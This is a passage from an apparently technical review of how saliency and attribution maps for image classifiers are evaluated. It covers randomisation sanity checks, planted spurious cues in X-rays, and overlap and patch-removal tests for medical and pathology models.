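$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the patch, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, $v_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Suppose a method draws fresh random noise every time, without using the network. The covariance is then about zero and the second fraction is tiny, so the index is close to zero, which indicates that the map has changed completely, and the method passes with close to the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may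 partly explain why they do so well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot recover that information, so the lake should score near zero both before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, scrambling one layer can leave even the class scores well correlated with the old ones. On a test that covers regions with blurred copies and tracks the prediction, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the ranking from the scrambling test. Several members of the team had helped develop LRP. Their argument explains why maps stay partly the same after partial scrambling, but not why Guided Backpropagation's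 maps did so when no trained layer was left. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation seems better for that result.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the advantage that noisy maps have. The largest gap in SSIM between methods then shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences. Their other version scrambles all the layers at once and checks whether the scores in the map become more disordered, so it doesn't need to compare two maps patch by patch.

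Researchers still infer too much from the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because random noise would also have produced low similarity. Failing the test on a suitable task is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing it shows at most that the map depends on the weights in some way.

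### A tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses planted cues to test whether explanations can reveal that a network relies on a cue its user does not know about. For example, an engineer might receive a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. The team trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a distinctive pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They call the tag and the stripes visible, and the blur non-visible because people tend not to notice it.

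To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they defined a **spurious score**. Let $j$ be the class that had the cue in training, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction with the cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without the cue} \neq j\big)$$

If 90 of 100 clean X-rays that the network assigns to other age groups switch to pre-puberty when the tag is pasted onto them, the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The wide gap between these cut-offs leaves little doubt about which networks use the cue, but it also excludes networks that use a cue only occasionally.

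The team then compared saliency maps, again with SSIM, in three ways.

- The **known-signal measure** takes a spurious network and an image containing the cue, and compares the map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. High values are good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** takes images without the cue, and compares the spurious network's maps with those of a normal network. High values are bad, because an engineer who has only clean images would see nothing unusual.
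- The **false-alarm measure** takes images with the cue, and again compares the two networks' maps. High values are bad here too, since the normal network ignores the cue and its maps should look different.

Adebayo and colleagues read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays they found:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
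|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps are useful if the engineer suspects the tag and looks at tagged images, but they are nearly useless for the blur even when she knows what to look for. The other tasks showed a similar pattern, with known-signal values for the tag ranging from 0.47 to 0.76 on knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 on dogs, while none for the blur exceeded 0.35. Some of that drop may come from the shape of the target, since a map of scattered points or thin outlines can't look much like a solid background region, but an engineer would face the same scattered points.

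Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, did best on the known tag but also had the most false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was above 0.4 for every method and task, and 0.61 for Guided Backpropagation on hands. A tag's sharp, high-contrast edges may be enough to make it bright in a map, so an engineer who sees a bright tag can't be sure that the network uses the tag.

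The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. But 0.37 is weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps of clean images did differ. Judging that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ when training starts from different random weights. The conclusion is still sensible, because a saliency map distributes scores over the image it is given and cannot mark a tag that isn't there.

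This measure also combines two obstacles, because the engineer doesn't know the cue and has no image that contains it. The biologists in the malaria study faced only the first obstacle. Whatever separates the two groups of smears is present in the smears, and the biologists could inspect as many maps of it as they liked. Their situation is closer to the test with the blur, where the cue is in the image but people overlook it.

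The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. In **TCAV**, a user collects example images of a concept, such as tagged X-rays, and the method measures how strongly a class score responds to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when somebody tested for them, but not the blur. When the team tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists look at, the results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. The second kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. Given a tagged X-ray, it ranked other tagged X-rays highly, but somebody had to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common. The team also tried an automated method, related to TCAV, that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for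 the stripes and the blur.

### The study with 200 participants

Similarity scores do not tell us what people conclude from a map, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study on the dog classifier. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The team told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw the network's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for use. The median ratings were:

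| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who did not know about the cue, no explanation led to a clear rejection of the spurious network. SmoothGrad lowered the median from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Telling people about possible cues did not lower the median further, although the known-signal scores for the tag suggest that they could have found the tag. Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the spurious network. TCAV labels its results with the concept's name, so they did not have to recognise anything in a heatmap.

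In 2020, some of the same researchers had found that attribution methods could identify a planted background. They knew the cue beforehand in that study, and Adebayo and colleagues think this explains much of the conflict in the literature. Most demonstrations that explanations expose shortcuts have involved shortcuts that researchers already suspected.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within months in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. Its subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", reverses that of the earlier paper. They replaced the human viewer with a second network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 of each to tell which kind of classifier an explanation came from, then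 tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The **Explainer Divergence Score** is the second network's accuracy on this test, so a score of 0.5 means the explanations did not help it tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

The images came from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The scores for Integrated Gradients heatmaps were 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. In the three-dimensional collection, the second network was at least 98% accurate even on clean images from classes that never had the cue. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would identify the classifier.

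They also found a weakness in the earlier measures. They built an ideal heatmap method, which always marks exactly the right region, and a useless one that outputs random noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. Their own score separated the two clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. The noise scored surprisingly high on the known-signal measure, given that Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have an SSIM far below 0.1. This may be because both fractions in the SSIM formula are close to 1, whatever the maps contain, if the values in both maps are small compared with the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. SSIM values from studies that scale their maps differently are therefore hard to compare, and it's safer to compare methods within one study than to rely on fixed thresholds for "weak" and "high".

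This only partly answers the 2022 study. The second network learned from 70 classifiers with the same fault it later had to detect, and Cardozo and colleagues trained it separately for each cue. Its users would not need to know where the cue was, but someone would have to provide networks known to have the fault and others known to be free of it. No such collection exists for the blood smears. A positive result would also show only that a network resembles the faulty ones, without describing the cue. The experiment does establish that heatmaps can contain more information about a network than people can extract by looking at them.

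### Chest X-rays and false alarms

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, moved closer to clinical practice by leaving the cue in the test images, since a hospital's images would also contain it. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. The networks' measured performance rose with this percentage and was almost perfect at 100%, so choosing by performance alone would have favored the worst networks.

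They measured how much of the cue lay within the top 10% of pixels in each map, and how much the map changed when they removed the cue. For both, they used only images on which the cue flipped the prediction. This ensures that the network relies on the cue in each image they explain, which the spurious score can't ensure because it is an average over many images.

SHAP did best among the methods for ordinary networks. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the lines. Sun and colleagues used a version that scores whole regions of the image. As they point out, a small tag is likely to fit inside one region, whereas a long thin line crosses many. Attri-Net, a network that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on that map, gave the best balance. It was the only method to show the lines in a form that people could interpret.

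Guided Backpropagation marked the cue to about the same extent whether or not the networks had learned to use it. This explains why, in the hand X-rays, it had both the highest score for finding the tag and the highest rate of false alarms. A method that marks every conspicuous object will mark a conspicuous cue even when the network ignores it. A study that reports only hits will overrate such methods, so any planted-feature test needs a control network that ignores the cue.

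Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network. Their evidence supports using it for small, compact marks, but does not extend to the blur, because all three of their cues were visible.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Tags and stripes are foreign objects in an X-ray, but in *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted the feature that the network is supposed to find. Their images are 64 pixels wide and contain T or L shapes, like Tetris pieces, over one of three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. The simplest task is to tell a T in one corner from an L in the opposite one. In a harder task, the shapes can lie anywhere and at several angles. In another, every image contains both shapes and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background), so neither shape alone predicts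 the label.

None of the sixteen attribution methods tested was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a network can use pixels just outside a shape to subtract the noise inside it, which makes those outside pixels suppressor variables. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods in both the moving-shapes task and the paired-signs task.

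The moving shapes resemble cells in a dish more than the other tasks do, but Clark and colleagues warn against making too much of that result. They had raised the contrast of the shapes until the networks could classify them, which also made the shapes unusually easy for an edge filter to outline. It is fair to conclude that a map can look right, and even score well against the known answer, without containing any information about the network. Beating an edge filter is a minimal test, and any study of cell images could easily include it.

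Clark and colleagues also found that networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps, possibly because the networks used different parts of the shapes. They defined the correct answer from how they generated the images and did not test which pixels each network relied on. Because a network may use only part of a shape, they chose measures that penalise omissions lightly. Their scores are therefore better at detecting importance assigned to irrelevant background than at showing whether a map is faithful to the particular network.

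### Synthetic images on the scale of a slide

All these images are small enough for a network to process in one piece. *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations* (Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick, 2022) presents large synthetic images that software has to cut into patches, as it does with whole-slide images. In each of six sets, the two classes differ in one or more known properties, such as brightness, the outline of large objects, or small dark discs inside a larger bright shape, which stand in for cancer cells in healthy tissue. A seventh set consists of cell outlines from 184 images of real lung cancer tissue, half from each of two cancer types.

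The team trained a standard CNN and a version with attention modules on single patches, each given the label of its image. They averaged the saliency scores in each patch, reassembled the patches into one map and marked those that scored more than twice the average. They rated the result with an F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the map marks more of the right patches and fewer wrong ones. The standard network scored 0.48 when the classes differed in extreme brightness and exactly 0 in the other six sets, including the lung images. The attention version scored between 0.35 and 0.69, with 0.39 on the lung images.

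A score of exactly 0 suggests that the maps were blank after thresholding. If a network scores all the patches about equally, none of them reaches the threshold of twice the average. In that case, the threshold may have contributed to the failure as much as the saliency method did, and a different cut-off could have given a less extreme result. The attention modules also worked within single patches, so the better scores are weak evidence about the attention heatmaps common in pathology, which compare patches across a slide.

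Machiraju and colleagues state that they measured plausibility and not faithfulness. They knew which objects differed between the classes but didn't check which ones the networks used. On the lung images, the standard network tended to classify patches better than the attention version, even though its maps marked nothing correctly. It must have used some information in those patches that the maps did not show and the benchmark could not identify.

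### From planted marks to natural features

Planted cues are simpler than most differences between cells. A tag has a fixed appearance and sharp borders, and the spurious networks in the radiograph experiments relied on it heavily. The mutation in the Parkinson's neurons may instead shift several properties slightly in many cells at once. A method that misses a bright tag will probably also miss such a shift, but finding the tag is much weaker evidence that a method would detect the shift.

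Another limitation is that nearly all of these tests score a map by the location of its highlighted pixels. This is enough for a tag, because anyone can read the tag in the highlighted corner and name it. But if an experimenter enlarged every nucleus in one class by 5%, a map that highlighted the nuclei would get a perfect score without showing that their size had changed. The background blur is the planted cue most like this, since it changes a property of a region without adding an object. Attribution methods also did worst on it.

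In a better test for cell images, people would write down what differs and then measure it in new images. One team could plant the cue and keep it secret from another team that has to name it. This would be closer to the biologist's situation than existing benchmarks are, but the first team can only plant a cue it has thought of and knows how to draw, while the cue in a natural dataset may be one nobody has thought of.

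Laboratories could still use planted cues to find out how sensitive their own tools are. With the blood smears, for example, they could add artificial specks to the images from infected patients, retrain the network, and repeat this with fainter and fainter specks. At some contrast the network would still use the specks, but the biologists would no longer find them in the maps. If the maps of the original network then showed nothing, the biologists could rule out specks above that contrast, provided the original network relied on them about as heavily as the retrained networks did. To rule out a change in the texture of the cells, they would have to plant such a change and repeat the test.

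## Comparisons of heatmaps with experts and with the model itself

Experimenters know where a planted cue is, but they don't know which features a network trained on ordinary medical images uses. Researchers have scored such a network's heatmaps in two other ways. Some ask experts to outline the disease and measure how much the heatmap overlaps with the outline. This measures plausibility, which is how well the heatmap agrees with expert judgment. Others remove the regions that the heatmap highlights and measure how much the network's prediction changes. This is an attempt to measure faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap reflects what the network uses. Only removal is possible when experts can't see the feature.

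### Overlap with expert outlines

The usual overlap score is **intersection over union** (IoU), which is the area that the heatmap and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 to 1. A heatmap has no edge, so calculating IoU first requires a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted.

In 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School published a benchmark of seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with ten common findings. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists. Two radiologists had drawn the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same images to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its IoU with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The networks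 were very good at recognising support devices, yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only about 36% of the images.

Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and on those with complicated shapes, probably in part because its grid is coarse. If a lesion fills a quarter of one grid square and the heatmap highlights exactly that square, the IoU is 0.25, although a map on that grid could hardly be more accurate. Grad-CAM beat the second group of radiologists on two findings. One was consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and people may disagree about where such a region ends. The team also pointed out that either the network or the attribution method could cause poor overlap.

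*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compares eight attribution methods with a baseline that uses the same heatmap for every patient, the average of all expert outlines in the training and validation data. The comparison uses X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. Heatmaps are scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a map marks most of the outlined pixels and few others.

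| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst attribution method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image, was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline. Pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the lungs, so a map can overlap well with the outlines even if it contains no information about the network or the patient. Without the average outline as a baseline, a score of 0.4 for pneumonia might have looked respectable. XRAI agreed best with the experts, but it failed the check with randomised weights, so it was not reliably sensitive to what the network had learned.

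Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two networks' heatmaps using the structural similarity index. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.98. They count low similarity against a method. This is harsh, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different cues, in which case their maps should differ, whereas the outlining networks had learned to reproduce the same outlines.

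An overlap score from one trained network is weak evidence about an attribution method. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between heatmaps and expert-marked regions of chest X-rays varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

### A radiologist's verdict on 3D scans

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of network on scans made up of many slices. The first was a 3D ResNet, a CNN that processes the whole stack at once, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM. The second was a transformer that encodes each slice separately and then combines the slices using attention weights. Its heatmaps are made by multiplying the attention given to each slice by the attention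 given to each patch within that slice.

A radiologist with five years of experience rated 50 randomly chosen heatmaps per dataset and network, without knowing which network each came from. The radiologist judged whether each heatmap highlighted the slices containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

| Scans | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: core |
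|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The ResNet was much better at diagnosis than these ratings suggest. On the chest scans, it gave a malignant nodule a higher score than a benign one about 92% of the time, against 95% for the transformer, so it must have used a lot of relevant information that its heatmaps did not locate. On the knee scans, the figures were 69% for the ResNet and 85% for the transformer, so the ResNet's poor performance may explain some of the failures there.

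The ratings come from one radiologist, and Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are subjective. The two sets of heatmaps also differ in both the network and the attribution method, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference in ratings. The attention maps are clearly more useful for finding a lesion, but the radiologist could not judge by looking at them whether the transformer's diagnosis depended on the highlighted tissue.

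### When there is nothing to outline

A low overlap is hard to interpret even when doctors know the signs of a disease. Glaucoma widens the cup, a depression in the optic disc at the back of the eye, and doctors look for this in photographs of the retina. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) applied nine attribution methods to twenty networks trained to detect glaucoma. The maps differed from one another and generally did not match the medical criteria. They often gave most weight to the background or to the sides of the disc nearest the nose and the temple.

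Sigut and colleagues conclude that the maps may be of little use as explanations for this task. That conclusion is fair if a doctor needs to recognise the evidence. But the maps could also be correctly showing that the networks use a sign doctors don't look for, or a shortcut in the background. Overlap with the cup cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Microscopists could see no difference to outline in the malaria smears. They could have outlined the red blood cells instead, because a sensible network should use them. A map that covered the cells would then have scored well whatever the network used. If the network relied on staining debris, a map that correctly marked the debris would have scored close to zero. Overlap with expert outlines therefore measures how closely a map matches what experts expect, even when the network uses something else.

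Visual inspection can also miss a change in the network's behaviour. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8% of the time. A commercial prototype's accuracy measure fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps did not change, so a radiologist comparing the maps with the anatomy would have had no warning of the drop.

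### Removing what the map highlights

The removal test does not require experts. It uses the deletion curves described earlier. A map is supposed to be better if the model's output falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are replaced.

As with occlusion, the removed pixels must be replaced with other values, and the output may fall merely because the resulting image looks unusual. *AttributionLab* (2023) examines this problem in an artificial setting where the relevant pixels are known. When the replacement values had not appeared in training, the pixel-removal test ranked attribution methods differently from a ranking based on the known pixels.

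The arrangement of the removed pixels also affects the score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes random masks, which contain no information about the network. These masks and some attribution methods remove isolated pixels scattered over the image, whereas Grad-CAM removes solid patches. The scattering itself contributes to the fall in output, so a noisy map can score better than a smooth one partly because it does more damage to the image.

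Researchers have tried several remedies. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports results for two kinds of filling, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image, which at least shows whether a ranking depends on that choice. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a new metric and reports a user study in which people's preferences matched its ranking better than those of older metrics. This is weak evidence that the metric measures faithfulness, because people's preferences measure plausibility.

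### Sixty tests on whole-slide images

Researchers can avoid this problem with whole-slide images. A MIL model accepts a bag with any number of patches, so they can remove one without replacing it. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used this to compare six ways of making slide heatmaps.

They trained models for ten tasks:

- **Classification:** detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, telling apart two types of lung cancer, and predicting human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck cancer and a TP53 gene mutation in lung cancer.
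- **Regression:** predicting the activity of the gene AURKA and a score for faulty DNA repair, both in breast cancer.
- **Survival:** predicting how long patients with breast, brain, kidney or colorectal cancer would live.

For each task they used three model designs. The simplest pools the patches with attention weights, as described earlier. The second is a transformer, in which every patch can influence how the model represents every other patch. The third, Mamba, passes information along the patches in sequence before pooling them. They ran each design on patch embeddings from each of two large pretrained networks, UNI2 and Virchow2, which makes 60 settings across the ten tasks.

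The six methods were attention, squared gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies the gradient by the embedding), Integrated Gradients, LRP and a perturbation method called Single. Single gives the model a bag containing only one patch and uses the output as that patch's score. All the heatmaps score whole patches, 128 micrometres wide, so they don't show which cells within a patch mattered.

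Some tasks need a reference point before a heatmap makes sense. The DNA-repair score has a clinical cut-off of 42, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues retrained the models for this score to predict the difference from 42. A positive patch score then counts as evidence for a result above the cut-off, and a negative one for a result below it.

They scored each heatmap by **patch flipping**. They sorted the patches of a slide by heatmap score, divided them into 100 equal groups and removed the groups one by one, recording the model's output $f$ after each step. They did this once starting with the highest-scoring patches and once starting with the lowest. With $X^{\text{high}}_m$ and $X^{\text{low}}_m$ for the bags left after $m$ steps in the two orders, the score, called the symmetric relevance gain, is

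$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\Big[f\big(X^{\text{low}}_m\big) - f\big(X^{\text{high}}_m\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model's output depends only on one particular tenth of the patches and falls steadily from 1 to 0 as those patches disappear. If the heatmap ranks them highest, removing the highest scores first brings the output to 0 after ten steps, and the average output is about 0.05. Removing the lowest scores first leaves the output at 1 for ninety steps, and the average is about 0.95, so the SRG is 0.9. A random heatmap would give about the same curve in both orders, so its SRG would be near 0.

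SRG values from different tasks are in different units, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the six methods and a random heatmap on each slide. Across all settings, the mean rank was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for LRP, 2.8 for Integrated Gradients, and between 4.4 and 5.9 for the other three methods. Attention heatmaps were often no more faithful than random ones, although they are the most common kind in pathology.

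The choice of encoder made little difference, but the model design mattered. LRP was best for transformers, and Single was best for the other two designs. The team had adapted LRP to MIL in earlier work, so it is reassuring that their own method did not perform best overall. Attention was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks. In lymph-node tumour detection with the simplest design and one of the encoders, it did not differ significantly from Integrated Gradients. That task may be easy for attention because the model only needs to find tumour patches.

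### Why attention maps did worse

Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily weighted patch may lower the output. For example, a slide might have two patches, one with attention 0.6 that would give an output of $-1$ on its own, and one with attention 0.4 that would give 3. With the simplest design and a linear final layer, the output for the slide is $0.6\times(-1) + 0.4\times 3 = 0.6$. The attention map ranks the first patch higher, but removing that patch gives the second all the attention and raises the output from 0.6 to 3. Single ranks the patches correctly, with scores of $-1$ and 3.

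*CAR-MIL* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, a standard attention model's confidence did not fall steadily as the patches with the most attention were removed. Squaring gradients removes their sign, which may be one reason squared gradients did badly in the benchmark. The sign matters most in regression and survival tasks, where a patch can raise or lower the prediction.

Attention has other weaknesses as an explanation. According to *ReaMIL* (2026), patches with high attention can be redundant. They may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and the remaining patches may be able to reproduce it without them. For example, if a slide contains hundreds of similar tumour patches, the model may give all its attention to a few of them but make the same prediction if those few were removed.

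Single has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how patches act in combination. This probably explains why LRP overtook it on transformers. The benchmark may also slightly favor Single, because removing the lowest-scoring patches first eventually leaves tiny bags of top-scoring patches, and Single chooses patches by how the model responds to a tiny bag.

### Do shortened slides resemble real ones?

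Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that patch flipping avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, because MIL models naturally handle bags of different sizes. This is convincing for single patches, since every patch that remains is real tissue, with no grey squares or blurred holes.

The bag as a whole can still differ from those used in training. During training, the models received random samples of 2,048 patches per slide, so each bag contained roughly the same mixture of tissue as its slide. A bag reduced to its highest-scoring 1% of patches may consist entirely of tumour cells, without the fat, connective tissue and normal glands that surround them on real slides. At the last step, no patches are left and the model receives an array of zeros.

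In *CHARTER*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prediction changes when a MIL model sees only part of a slide. They kept at most 1,024 patches, chosen either at random or by the size of each patch's internal representation. For the TP53 mutation, random selection shifted the predicted probability by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, depending on the model, while selection by size shifted it by 0.16 to 0.23. Using fewer patches therefore has little effect in itself, but changing the mix of patches can have a larger one. The experiment cannot show whether the predictions shifted because relevant evidence was missing or because the models are unreliable on an unusual set of patches.

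The shift also affects comparisons between explanations. Jung and colleagues drew 32 patches at random from each shortlist and checked how often they reproduced two predictions, the one from the full slide and the one from the shortlist. Of 15 comparisons between the two shortlists, only six had a clear winner for both predictions, and in four of those six the winner depended on which prediction was used. An explanation can therefore look excellent when judged against the shortlist's prediction but fail to explain the prediction from the full slide. Patch flipping avoids this mistake because it always starts from the full slide.

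The SRG gives some further protection because both removal orders pass through bags of the same sizes, so an effect of size alone largely cancels out. The random heatmap also provides a check. An effect of the mixture does not cancel, so it would be a mistake to treat small differences in SRG as meaningful. However, the gap between the three best methods and attention was large and appeared in nearly all the settings.

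### Explanation tools that disagree

Yesil Science's news item *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026) said that the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most", and that developers have to choose between explanations that look right to people and explanations that are true to the model. The figures in the underlying paper, published in *Diagnostics* in June, are less dramatic.

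In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) trained three CNNs to recognise tumour in small patches of lymph node. The study scored five kinds of heatmap by their overlap with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 patches, and by how much the predicted probability dropped on average as the top-ranked pixels were replaced with the image's mean value. The overlap figures below are for the most accurate network, and the drops are averages over all three.

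| Method | Overlap (IoU) | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, ranked first on overlap and second on faithfulness. SHAP ranked first on faithfulness, and its overlap was not significantly lower than Grad-CAM++'s. Apart from SHAP, the methods rank in the same order on both measures, so there is little evidence here of the supposed trade-off between plausible and faithful maps.

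The methods highlighted partly different areas. Costa da Silva measured the agreement between pairs of heatmaps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and found values from 0.52 to 0.71. If two heatmaps highlight equally large areas, a coefficient of 0.52 means that about half of each area lies inside the other. If those areas were placed at random, the expected coefficient would equal the fraction of the image that each covers. A value of 0.52 is therefore strong agreement if the areas are small, but no better than chance if each covers half the image.

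Costa da Silva treats the higher values as evidence that the shared regions drive the decision. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the methods could all tend to highlight dark, crowded nuclei whether or not the network relies on them. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its overlap with pathologists, and takes this as a sign that the networks learned relevant features. The correlation uses 15 combinations of method and network, but only three networks. If accuracy and overlap were unrelated, three networks would still rank in the same order on both one time in six.

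A method's ranking can change sharply with the standard used to judge it. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) used patches from the same lymph-node collection, but compared heatmaps with those of ProtoPNet instead of pathologists' outlines. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies an image by its similarity to stored examples and shows where the similar parts are. LIME was among the methods that overlapped least with ProtoPNet's maps, whereas one version of it ranked second against the pathologists' outlines. The two studies used different versions of LIME and different networks, which may explain some of the difference. ProtoPNet is also trained separately, so its maps do not necessarily show what another network responds to.

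Even variants of one method can produce conflicting heatmaps. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows 15 heatmaps for one network's prediction on a single pneumonia X-ray, made with different rules for LRP and a related method. Several highlight the cloudy area in the lower lung, while others give considerable weight to normal anatomy and the background. Choosing a map because it marks the cloudy area would guarantee a plausible explanation, but the choice would be based on the doctor's diagnosis rather than on how the network made its prediction.

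Patch flipping is a better way to choose between heatmaps. For a model that predicts survival in kidney cancer, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues show a slide on which Single and LRP highlight similar areas and attention highlights quite different ones. Across the test slides for that model, LRP was the most faithful method and attention was often no better than random, so there is good reason to disregard the attention map. When two methods do about equally well, as Single and LRP often did, a difference between their maps may come from what each method measures. On a breast cancer slide, both marked the same parts of the tumour as evidence for faulty DNA repair, but only LRP distinguished tissue that counted as evidence against faulty repair from tissue that made no difference.

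### From faithful maps to tissue

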